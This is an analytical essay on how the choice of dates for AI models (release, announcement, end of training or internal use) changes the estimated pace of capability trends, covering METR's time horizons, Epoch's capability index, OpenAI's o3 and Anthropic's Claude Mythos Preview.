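Errors in the scores affect the trend in the same way. At 196 days per doubling, a nine-month error in GPT-2's date distorts the trend about as much as an error of a factor of 2.5 in its time horizon. When METR revised its tasks, the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, but the doubling time for the whole trend stayed at 196 days. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

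Kwa and colleagues checked the original 2019–2025 trend in several ways, including replacing release dates with estimated training dates, and found their results largely robust to such changes, as the arithmetic would suggest. This is reassuring about the long trend, but much less so about any faster trend fitted to its last year or two.

### If the line starts later

Some critics of METR's chart would remove GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they think the AI industry changed too much after GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT for the earlier models to be part of the same pattern. The change in what "release" meant gives this argument some support. In 2019 OpenAI was publishing research, and a release could consist of a blog post, a small version of the model and a promise to reconsider in six months. By 2023 it usually meant that customers could use the product that day.

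The main evidence on the other side is that Kwa and colleagues measured the later models first. They had only two models from 2023 and wide error bars, so they wrote very short tasks to score GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well. A line fitted only to models since 2023, on the longer tasks, gave a doubling time of 191 days and matched the older models well when extended backwards. That agreement has weakened because METR's revised scores give a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023.

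Removing the early models also gives more influence to whichever model then comes first. The table shows doubling times in days for three versions of the line, calculated from METR's original scores with one model's date moved at a time.

| Date changed | From GPT-2 (17 models) | From GPT-3.5 (15 models) | From GPT-4 (14 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 164 | 165 |
| GPT-2 to 5 November 2019 | 184 | – | – |
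| GPT-3.5 to 30 November 2022 | 194 | 147 | – |
| GPT-4 to mid-August 2022 | 199 | 179 | 194 |

Dropping GPT-2 and GPT-3 to avoid their doubtful dates makes the trend depend more on the dates of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are also doubtful. With METR's dates, progress since GPT-4 looks faster than the long trend, with a doubling time of 165 days rather than 196. Dating GPT-4 to the end of its pretraining nearly removes the difference, giving doubling times of 194 and 199 days.

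This overstates the correction because it leaves every later model at its release date, though those models had lags too. If each also had a seven-month lag, shifting every model would leave the doubling time since GPT-4 at 165 days. With lags between zero and seven months, it would fall between 165 and 194 days. The August date also fits the launch version's score poorly, for the reasons above.

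With the revised scores, more of the speed-up since 2023 could be real. If dating GPT-4 earlier lengthened the 131-day doubling time by the same 17%, it would rise to about 154 days, still much shorter than 196. So GPT-4's long wait before release could account for most of the speed-up in METR's original data, but probably for less than half of it in the revised data.

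## o3, announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025

The question of which date to use for OpenAI's o3 came up while people were using METR's chart to make forecasts, when o3 was the newest and highest point on it. For GPT-2 and GPT-4, the question is mostly historical.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December, the last of its "12 Days of OpenAI". The company published strong test results but, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), did not say when customers might get the model. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it. METR published its evaluation the same day and put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half. The previous record was just under an hour, set by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February.

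The first reactions dated o3 by its announcement. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a newsletter article from December 2024, called the model a step change and stressed that it came only three months after the first version of o1. The gap between the releases of o1-preview and o3 was seven months.

### Ruthenis's thought experiment

In early May 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued that the four-month wait for o3's release undermined METR's whole trend. On METR's trend line, the time horizon doubled every seven months, and o3 was far above that line. Ruthenis asked what would have happened if METR's test had existed in December and OpenAI had invited METR to run it on o3 then.

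Ruthenis took o1's horizon as 40 minutes and o3's as 90, and counted 98 days between the two announcements. Seven months contain about 2.14 such intervals, so the growth per seven months would have been

$$\left(\frac{90}{40}\right)^{2.14} \approx 5.67$$

instead of the expected 2. By the time Ruthenis was writing, 135 days had passed since o3's announcement. At that pace, the best public model should have had a horizon of about 4.6 hours, and there was no hint of one. Ruthenis conceded that METR would have fitted more than two points, but thought that progress would still have looked about half a year behind schedule.

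With o3 in April, the same models seemed to show the opposite. The horizon had grown by half in the 51 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a rate Ruthenis converted to roughly a fourfold increase every seven months. Progress seemed to look much too fast or much too slow depending on when METR happened to get access to one model.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 98 days start with o1-preview, while the 40 minutes are the score of the full o1, which came out twelve weeks later. (The count also ends on 19 December, a day early, but this makes no practical difference.) METR scored o1-preview separately, at 22 minutes, though 12 September could arguably count as o1's announcement date because o1-preview was an early version of it. The table shows the doubling time for each pairing, using METR's original scores and the revised ones it published in January 2026.

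| Start and end of the interval | Days | Doubling time, original scores | Doubling time, revised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview's date with o1's score, to o3's announcement (Ruthenis) | 98 | 84 days | 59 days |
| o1's release to o3's announcement | 15 | 13 days | 9 days |
| o1's release to o3's release | 132 | 113 days | 79 days |
| o1-preview's release to o3's announcement | 99 | 49 days | 37 days |
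| o1-preview's release to o3's release | 216 | 106 days | 81 days |

The original scores are 22, 40 and 90 minutes for o1-preview, o1 and o3, and the revised ones are 19, 38 and 121.

Giving o1-preview its own score would have shortened the doubling time in Ruthenis's example to seven weeks. Using the full o1's own date shortens it to 13 days, which is absurd because it implies an 85,000-fold increase in seven months. That figure is based on the time between the full o1's release and o3's announcement. The two rows that use release dates for both models give similar doubling times of 113 and 106 days.

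Those figures are also uncertain, because METR's original 95% interval for o3 ran from 48 to 165 minutes. If o1's 40 minutes were exactly right, the 113 days could be anything from 65 to about 500. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the chart, points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that included o3 and most of its 2025 successors.

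### The replies

One commenter asked whether Ruthenis also disliked Moore's law, which ties growth in the number of transistors on a chip to the calendar. The commenter agreed that release dates were imperfect but thought that release lags varied too little to matter much. On this view, the trend is reliable only over several releases and can't date anything to within six months. The four months between o3's announcement and release fall within that margin.

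A member of the METR team answered the thought experiment more directly, explaining that METR's regression uses release dates. If METR had tested o3 in December, the point would still have gone in April unless OpenAI had also released the model in December. The researcher agreed that testing dates or announcement dates would be more arbitrary. METR's data put o3 in April, although its founding paper defines the date by announcement.

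The same researcher listed reasons why any single model might be off by a couple of months or by a factor of two in its horizon. A lab can change its release schedule, a model may happen to suit METR's tasks, or it may work badly with the software METR uses to run it. There is good evidence for the last of these. When METR later switched software, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, which equals nearly two months of progress at the seven-month doubling time. Such errors average out over many models, so the researcher preferred to ask whether the trend had sped up over the last year or two.

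Ruthenis still objected that the earlier models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had all sat almost exactly on METR's line, while the first record-setter after METR published it had not. One would expect this if the line were overfitted, meaning that it followed the existing data too closely to predict anything new. This is a better argument than the thought experiment, because a trend should be judged by how well it predicts models its authors haven't seen.

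But the models just before o3 were already ahead of trend. On METR's original scores, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both about three months ahead of a line fitted to the record-holders from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues had also suggested, before o3 came out, that growth might have sped up in 2024. So o3 looks more like another sign of a faster trend than a sudden break from the old one.

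Ruthenis then partly withdrew the argument. After trying other fits, Ruthenis wrote that o3 didn't break the trend as badly as it had seemed to, and was basically on it with GPT-2 and GPT-3 excluded. Without those two models, Ruthenis found a much cleaner trend, with a doubling time of around 130 days.

METR's original scores only partly support the retraction. The next table shows o3's lead over three lines, each of which starts with a different model and runs up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaving out o3.

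| First model in the line | Doubling time | o3's lead, dated April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 210 days | about 6½ months |
| GPT-3.5 | 181 days | 4 months |
| GPT-4o | 121 days | less than 1 month |

Removing GPT-2 and GPT-3 cuts o3's lead by more than a third, to four months. o3 falls on the line only if the line starts in May 2024, which also excludes GPT-3.5 and the first versions of GPT-4. Ruthenis's figure of 130 days is much closer to the last of these lines than to the second. Dating o3 by its announcement would add almost four months to each lead, putting it well ahead of even the fast line.

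### A different o3

All of this assumes that the model OpenAI showed in December was the model METR measured in April. Another commenter, Brendan Halstead, objected that the two seemed completely different, and OpenAI has confirmed that they were not the same.

The evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. OpenAI invited the foundation to take part in the December announcement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

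The released model did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published six days after the release, gives it 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to rank. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. OpenAI also said that customers would not get as much computing power per problem as o3-preview had used.

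Some of the drop is only weak evidence of a difference in general ability. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training, but did not train the public model on them directly. The public model could also interpret images, which o3-preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.

METR has never published a score for o3-preview, and that tuning makes it hard to guess how the model would have done on METR's tasks. More computing power might have helped it. But most of METR's tasks involve writing and running software, and OpenAI (2025) says the released o3 uses tools such as web browsing and Python while it reasons. If OpenAI added much of that skill between December and April, o3-preview might have scored well below an hour and a half.

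The December date therefore has no matching time horizon. Plotting the April score at the December date credits OpenAI with a result it may not yet have been able to produce. Ruthenis's imagined test would have measured o3-preview and could have given a result above or below 90 minutes. OpenAI hasn't published the date it finished training the released o3.

Confusing the two systems can cause large errors in a chart of ARC-AGI scores. Pairing the December date with the April score places 53% four months too early. Pairing the April date with the December score credits the released o3 with at least 76%, though it reached 53% in ARC Prize's ranked tests. Treating o3-preview as a separate model that OpenAI never released avoids both errors.

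### The trend after o3

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and METR put its horizon at 138 minutes. If o3 is dated to April, the horizon doubled about every 110 days between o1 and o3, then every 200 days between o3 and GPT-5. If o3 is dated to December, the horizon more than doubled in about two weeks, then had a doubling time of more than a year. The average doubling time from o1 to GPT-5 is the same either way, at about 140 days (or 98 with METR's revised scores).

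The same thing happens in lines fitted to many models. The table gives doubling times in days with o3 at each of its two dates. If o3 were dated to December, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would no longer be a record-holder, because it came out two months later with a lower score. The last column therefore leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Models in the line | o3 in April | o3 in December | o3 in December, without Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
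|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3, original scores | 115 | 103 | 87 |
| o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, original scores | 146 | 179 | 190 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, original scores | 165 | 166 | 166 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, revised scores | 131 | 131 | 131 |

In spring 2025, o3 was the last and highest point, so dating it by its announcement instead of its release made the trend line steeper and progress look faster. By November, it was one of the first points in a line covering the past year, so using the announcement date made that line flatter. o3's date makes almost no difference to lines that start with GPT-4.

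METR's revised doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The earlier estimate was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211, so the two are compatible. The release dates stayed the same, but early versions of GPT-4 scored lower and newer models, including o3, scored higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which explains part of the change. Ruthenis used the old scores, so the match with Ruthenis's estimate of 130 days is mostly luck.

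The faster pace has continued as METR has added models. A chart by Dror Poleg, built on METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall, with models dated by release. Epoch's separate index also shows faster progress from around the time of the first reasoning models.

Forecasts from the spring of 2025 offer another check. In *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a forum discussion of the April result, METR's Thomas Kwa noted that o3 was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin. Kwa calculated that if the horizon kept doubling every three and a half months, as it had over the previous year, it would reach 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could measure, in another 12 months. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, almost 13 months after o3's release.

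A model with the 4.6-hour horizon in Ruthenis's example arrived on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, more than six months later than the extrapolation predicted. Ruthenis had offered the extrapolation to show how badly a trend can mislead, and a line drawn through two announcement dates did mislead badly. METR's researchers were right that release dates over several years give a much more reliable trend. But Ruthenis was also right to distrust the seven-month line as a guide to 2025, because horizons kept growing faster than it predicted even when models were dated by release.

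## The 2024 acceleration and the arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that progress across the whole frontier sped up around that time. Epoch has analysed this acceleration three times, always dating models by release or publication.

### Epoch's three analyses

Epoch AI's first analysis put a break in the ECI in April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, 85% faster (90% in the headline). The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch resampled the record-holders 2,000 times, the bent line beat the straight one in 90% of samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* describes the scores from before 2023 as very uncertain. Epoch also fitted a bent line to METR's time horizons and found a smaller acceleration of 40%,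 in October 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested which of eight curves best predicts the performance of later models. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some point, measured how far off the curve's predictions were over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

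Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that labs have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend harder to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

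The September 2026 analysis applies the two-line approach to newer ECI data. Epoch AI fits one line to 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Each model held the record for its own group when it came out. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year and the reasoning line rises 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other.

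### Two sets of doubtful dates

One of the 17 record-holders in the first analysis appears to have the wrong date. Epoch AI gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and dated it to 24 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the break. In Epoch AI's newer data, the May version scores 127.2 and the version released on 24 September scores 132.7.

Gemini 1.5 Pro would not have set a record on that date, because o1-mini had come out twelve days earlier with a higher score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, would replace Gemini 1.5 Pro among the record-holders. Refitting the bent line with this change moves the break five weeks later, to 13 May 2024, and gives slopes of 8.2 and 16.3 points a year. The acceleration grows slightly, from 85% to 98%.

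The dates matter more for METR's time horizons. Epoch's table dates several models by the tested version's date or by full release, while METR uses the date when the model's name first appeared. With Epoch's dates, GPT-3.5 comes after the much better GPT-4, and GPT-4o comes after better models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither counts as a record-holder. The table below compares bent-line fits to the same scores using each set of dates.

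| | Epoch's dates | METR's dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 November 2019 | 14 February 2019 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18 September 2023 | 15 March 2022 |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 13 May 2024 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Best-fitting break | early October 2024 | mid-May 2024 |
| Doubling time before the break | 200 days | 225 days |
| Doubling time after the break | 140 days | 135 days |
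| Acceleration | 43% | 66% |

With METR's dates, once Gemini's is corrected, both measures break in May 2024, and the accelerations are closer in size. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* had judged from the plot that the break could be as late as mid-2024. May 2024 is four months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview. But a bent line has to be continuous, so if the frontier jumped in September, the fit will tend to put the bend before the jump.

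### Moving the reasoning models back

How far to move the break depends on how long OpenAI had reasoning models before it released one. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that the project had continued under the name Strawberry. If OpenAI already had a model as good as o1-preview at the time of the first report, it took almost ten months to release it. Zero to ten months is a generous range for the delay, because school-level mathematics is well short of what o1-preview could do.

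Moving every reasoning model earlier by the same amount changes where their line starts but leaves its slope at 14 points a year. The line starts in June 2024 with a three-month shift and in November 2023 with a ten-month shift.

Shifting the reasoning models to earlier dates while leaving the non-reasoning models in place increases the jump between the two lines, because the reasoning line then starts when the other line was lower. The jump is 4.7 points with no shift, 6.3 with a three-month shift and 10 with a ten-month shift. But non-reasoning models had lags too, and if the lags were equal for both groups, both lines would move together and the jump would stay at 4.7 points.

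The reasoning models on Epoch's chart stay close to a straight line for 21 months, up to June 2026, so the ECI doesn't so far support the view of some people that the faster slope was temporary. A commenter in *METR Time Horizons* based that view on METR's stricter measure, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. The commenter saw stagnation after GPT-4, then a fast rise as labs scaled up reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), and after o3 a return to the earlier slope at a higher level.

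### The change in lags it would take

In the first analysis, progress ran at 1.85 times its old rate for 19 months. If the underlying progress was steady, labs would have had to shorten the lag between finishing a model and releasing it by about 16 months (0.85 × 19) to produce that apparent speedup. It is implausible that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was finished around the start of 2023, when OpenAI was still working on the weaker GPT-4.

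The September analysis is even harder to explain this way. The change in slope would require a cut of 25 months, and the 4.7-point jump would require almost nine months more. METR's smaller acceleration is easier to explain. A cut of six months would be enough with Epoch's dates, and labs could quite easily have made one, but with METR's dates it would take a year.

Lags may also have grown before the break, as OpenAI's did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would have made the earlier slope too flat. If a stretch of the chart lasts $\Delta d$ years, covers $\Delta C$ points, and the lag changes by $\Delta L$ during it, the true pace is

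$$b = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta d - \Delta L}$$

The next table applies this to both halves of Epoch's first analysis. The lags are assumptions, chosen to show how much a rise and fall in the lag could change the results.

| Lag in December 2021, April 2024 and November 2025 | True pace before, points a year | True pace after, points a year | Acceleration left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same throughout | 8.3 | 15.5 | 85% |
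| 7, 7 and 0 months | 8.3 | 11.4 | 36% |
| 0, 3 and 0 months | 9.3 | 13.4 | 43% |
| 3, 7 and 2 months | 9.7 | 12.3 | 26% |
| 0, 7 and 0 months | 11.1 | 11.4 | 2% |

The acceleration almost disappears in the last row, even with lags no longer than GPT-4's, but that row is an extreme case. The chart begins with research models that their developers never released. These are plotted by when their results were published, which is always some time after training ends. Labs also needed some time to test their models of late 2025 before releasing them. In addition, the seven months are counted from the end of GPT-4's pretraining. The finished model was released at most a little over three months after it was completed, so the third row is a better guide to the largest effect for finished models.

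The lag could have risen to about seven months and then fallen to two, which would remove more than two-thirds of the acceleration in the first analysis, but there is no particular evidence that lags peaked in spring 2024. The September analysis is less sensitive to changes in lag. Even if the lag was ten months for the first reasoning models and only two for the latest, their true pace would be about 10 points a year, 60% above the non-reasoning line. The acceleration is very probably real, but a doubling is less certain than Epoch's fits suggest.

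### Separate breaks at OpenAI and Anthropic

The frontier combines models from labs that may have sped up at different times. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argued this in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. In this account, the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, which then led for so long that its trend nearly matched the industry's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI.

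nostalgebraist's point is that the frontier has not doubled its speed twice. Each lab did so once, so it might have been for the same reason. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research, but nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later.

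Epoch's September data support part of this. Ten of the 13 record-holding reasoning models came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The table's trend lines are fitted to each lab's own record-holders, including models that did not lead the industry.

| Lab | Earlier models | Points a year | Later models | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.0 | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.1 |
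| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 18.9 |

A bent line fits Anthropic's models best with a break in late September 2025, much as nostalgebraist described, and less well with a break in September 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement rose from near zero, estimated from only four versions of GPT-4, to 14 points a year. Anthropic was already improving almost that fast before its break, partly because it was catching up from well behind, and then sped up by about half. nostalgebraist was writing two months after Epoch collected these data, and newer models may have made Anthropic's line steeper by then.

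Anthropic's break also depends heavily on Claude Fable 5. Without it, the later slope falls to 16.2 points a year, and the bent line and a straight one score almost the same on AIC and BIC. The faster stretch had lasted only eight months by June 2026, so shortening Anthropic's release lag by a little over four months would be enough to produce the whole 51% acceleration. No plausible change in lag could produce all of OpenAI's acceleration.

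### When the lead changes hands

The frontier across all labs can steepen even when no lab is speeding up. Suppose the leading lab gains 6 points a year and a rival gains 14. The frontier rises 6 points a year until the rival overtakes the leader, and 14 points a year after that.

Company revenue is a parallel case. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold a year so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

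A lab's acceleration may also appear on the frontier long after it happened. Anthropic's best-fitting break is in September 2025, but the company did not take the ECI record until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. A chart of record-holders therefore shows almost none of this faster progress until more than eight months after it began.

Release lags affect when the lead changes. At the later slopes in the table, Anthropic gains 4.8 points a year on OpenAI. One extra month before each Anthropic release lowers the company's line by 1.6 points, which takes about four months to make up. A modest difference in release practice can therefore move the change of lead, and the bend that comes with it, by much of a year.

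A change in one lab's release lag can even create the change of lead. Two hypothetical labs might both improve by 14 points a year. One is always 5 points better when training ends, but it waits eight months to release its models while the other waits two. The extra six months lower it by 7 points on the chart, so it appears 2 points behind. If it cuts its lag to two months, it appears 5 points ahead. In the year that includes the change, the frontier rises by 19 points instead of 14, an apparent acceleration of 36%, although neither lab is improving any faster than before.

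### Coding agents or reinforcement learning

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic offers the competing explanation for the company's acceleration. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

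A ratio of two fits both this explanation and nostalgebraist's, because late reinforcement learning could also produce it. Anthropic's record is more informative. Its first reasoning model on Epoch's list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points above the previous October's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over the next five months, up to Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best score rose by only 2.6 points. So at first, reasoning gave Anthropic a jump in score but no lasting increase in its rate of progress. nostalgebraist could still be right if Anthropic did not scale up reinforcement learning until later in 2025.

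dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a mixture of causes after replotting METR's chart of Anthropic's models. The chart uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks. dprkay expected a substantial jump when Anthropic moved to Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration from using those models internally. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep matches the data quite well, though dprkay accepts that METR's assessment counts against a jump alone. Coding agents would then have to explain a smaller acceleration than the doubling METR reports.

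## Claude Mythos Preview, a jump whose size depends on its date

The jump in dprkay's fit comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, but how far above depends on the date the chart gives it, and it has no release date.

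### From first internal use to a public release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get a first early version of Mythos Preview |
| March | METR tests an early version |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives selected partners access |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 |
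| 8 May | METR publishes its result |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, the first model of the Mythos class that anyone can use |

The internal availability date is unusually exact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. So, for the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to a model, to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff got the first version on 24 February.

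That version was not the finished model. Anthropic reports scores for the final snapshot unless it says otherwise, and it presumably completed that snapshot between 24 February and 7 April. METR's score is also for an early version, which its chart labels "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". The date of METR's result is a poor guide to the model's age, because METR needs at least a week or two for an evaluation and may publish the result long after starting.

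When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, is a newer model. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for trusted partners, but adds safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and hacking. So 9 June is the release date of the model class, and the closest thing Mythos Preview has to a release date.

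### Five months above the old line

Anthropic introduced its AECI in the same system card. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its own models, keeps only those that set a new company record, and fits a line that bends at a chosen model. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one to get what it calls the slope ratio.

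Anthropic tried three break points, and the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

The two results differ so much because so little data lies after the break. If the break is at Opus 4.6, only Mythos Preview comes after it, so the later slope is one model's gain divided by the time since Opus 4.6's release. If the break is at Opus 4.5, the later segment lasts 134 days and includes Opus 4.6, which was close to the old trend, so the same jump looks much gentler. Neither ratio is a good estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing in spring 2026, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would last.

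The distance from the old line is more informative. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which leaves Mythos Preview out of the fit, as it should. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, and Opus 4.7 is 1.0 above. In months ahead of trend, Mythos Preview's lead is

$$m = 12 \times \frac{5.8}{13.6} \approx 5.1$$

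and Opus 4.7's is a little under one.

METR's measurement does little to settle the size of the jump. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Todd, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours, so the interval is consistent with no improvement. If horizons doubled every 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023, a model announced 61 days after Opus 4.6 should reach about 19 hours, and one that was also five months ahead of the trend should reach 44. Both figures fall within the interval. With the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024, they become 23 and 76 hours, and only the first falls within it. But METR's longest tasks take people around 30 hours, so it could hardly distinguish a 44-hour horizon from a 76-hour one.

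### The same gain at different speeds

If Opus 4.6 was on the old line, Mythos Preview scored about 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6. The line would have risen 2.3 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6's release and Mythos Preview's announcement, and the remaining 5.8 points are Mythos Preview's lead over the line. A rough reading of Anthropic's April chart also gives about 8 points, from 153 to 161.

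The next table keeps the gain fixed and changes only Mythos Preview's date.

| Date given to Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6's release | Points a year | Multiple of the old pace | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 19 | 155 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| 7 April, announcement | 61 | 48 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 9 June, first general release of its class | 124 | 24 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

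The apparent pace varies by a factor of more than six depending on the date used, while the lead only about doubles. Redating a model by one month changes its lead by one month, but it can change the pace by any amount, because the pace is calculated by dividing by the time between two neighbouring models.

The last row needs a correction, because nobody outside a small group could use Mythos Preview on 9 June. The public got Fable 5 instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.29, against 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. With the extra 2.4 points, the pace since Opus 4.6 is 31 points a year, or 2.3 times the old pace, and the lead returns to 5.1 months. The public therefore got about the same lead as the partners had, but two months later. A chart of released models, such as Epoch's public frontier, shows the jump only on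 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff first had a model of this class.

In the spring, Todd noticed that the size of the jump depended on the date used. Todd read Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in two months, or in three if full release took another month. The full release took two more months and was of a different model.

Anthropic's own figures may also contain a dating discrepancy. A slope of 67.4 points a year over 61 days implies a gain of 11.3 points, well above the 8.1 derived from the Opus 4.7 card. The difference could arise because Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds models. Anthropic might also have used an earlier date, since a gain of 8.1 points gives the same slope if Mythos Preview is dated to about 21 March.

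### Moving one model and leaving the other

The 155 points a year in the table's first row is an error. It relies on a 19-day gap between the public release of Opus 4.6 and 24 February, by which time Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview. Staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too, and the calculation leaves out that period. The error is easy to make because an internal use date seems right for charting what Anthropic could build.

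Suppose Opus 4.6 spent $x$ days in internal use before 5 February. The pace between the two internal dates is then

$$\frac{365 \times 8.1}{19 + x}$$

points a year.

| Days Opus 4.6 spent in internal use before release | Days between the two internal dates | Points a year | Multiple of the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 155 | 11.4 |
| 14 | 33 | 89 | 6.6 |
| 42 | 61 | 48 | 3.6 |
| 90 | 109 | 27 | 2.0 |

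Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement. If Opus 4.6 was too, dating both models by the start of internal use moves both points 42 days to the left and leaves the pace unchanged. If Opus 4.6 was in internal use for longer, the jump looks slower than it does with announcement dates, while a shorter period would make it look faster. The direction of the correction is therefore unknown until someone finds out how long Opus 4.6 was in internal use before its announcement.

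The lead over the trend also has to be recalculated using internal dates for all the models on the line. Mythos Preview's lead then becomes 6.5 months minus the average time the earlier models spent in internal use. An average of one month leaves a lead of 5.5 months, and an average of three months leaves 3.5. The lead would disappear only if Anthropic's earlier models had spent an average of 6.5 months in internal use, which would be a long time for a company that released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5.

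In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic waited longer to evaluate Mythos Preview than its other models. If so, its release lag was longer than usual, and dating it by announcement makes its lead look too small.

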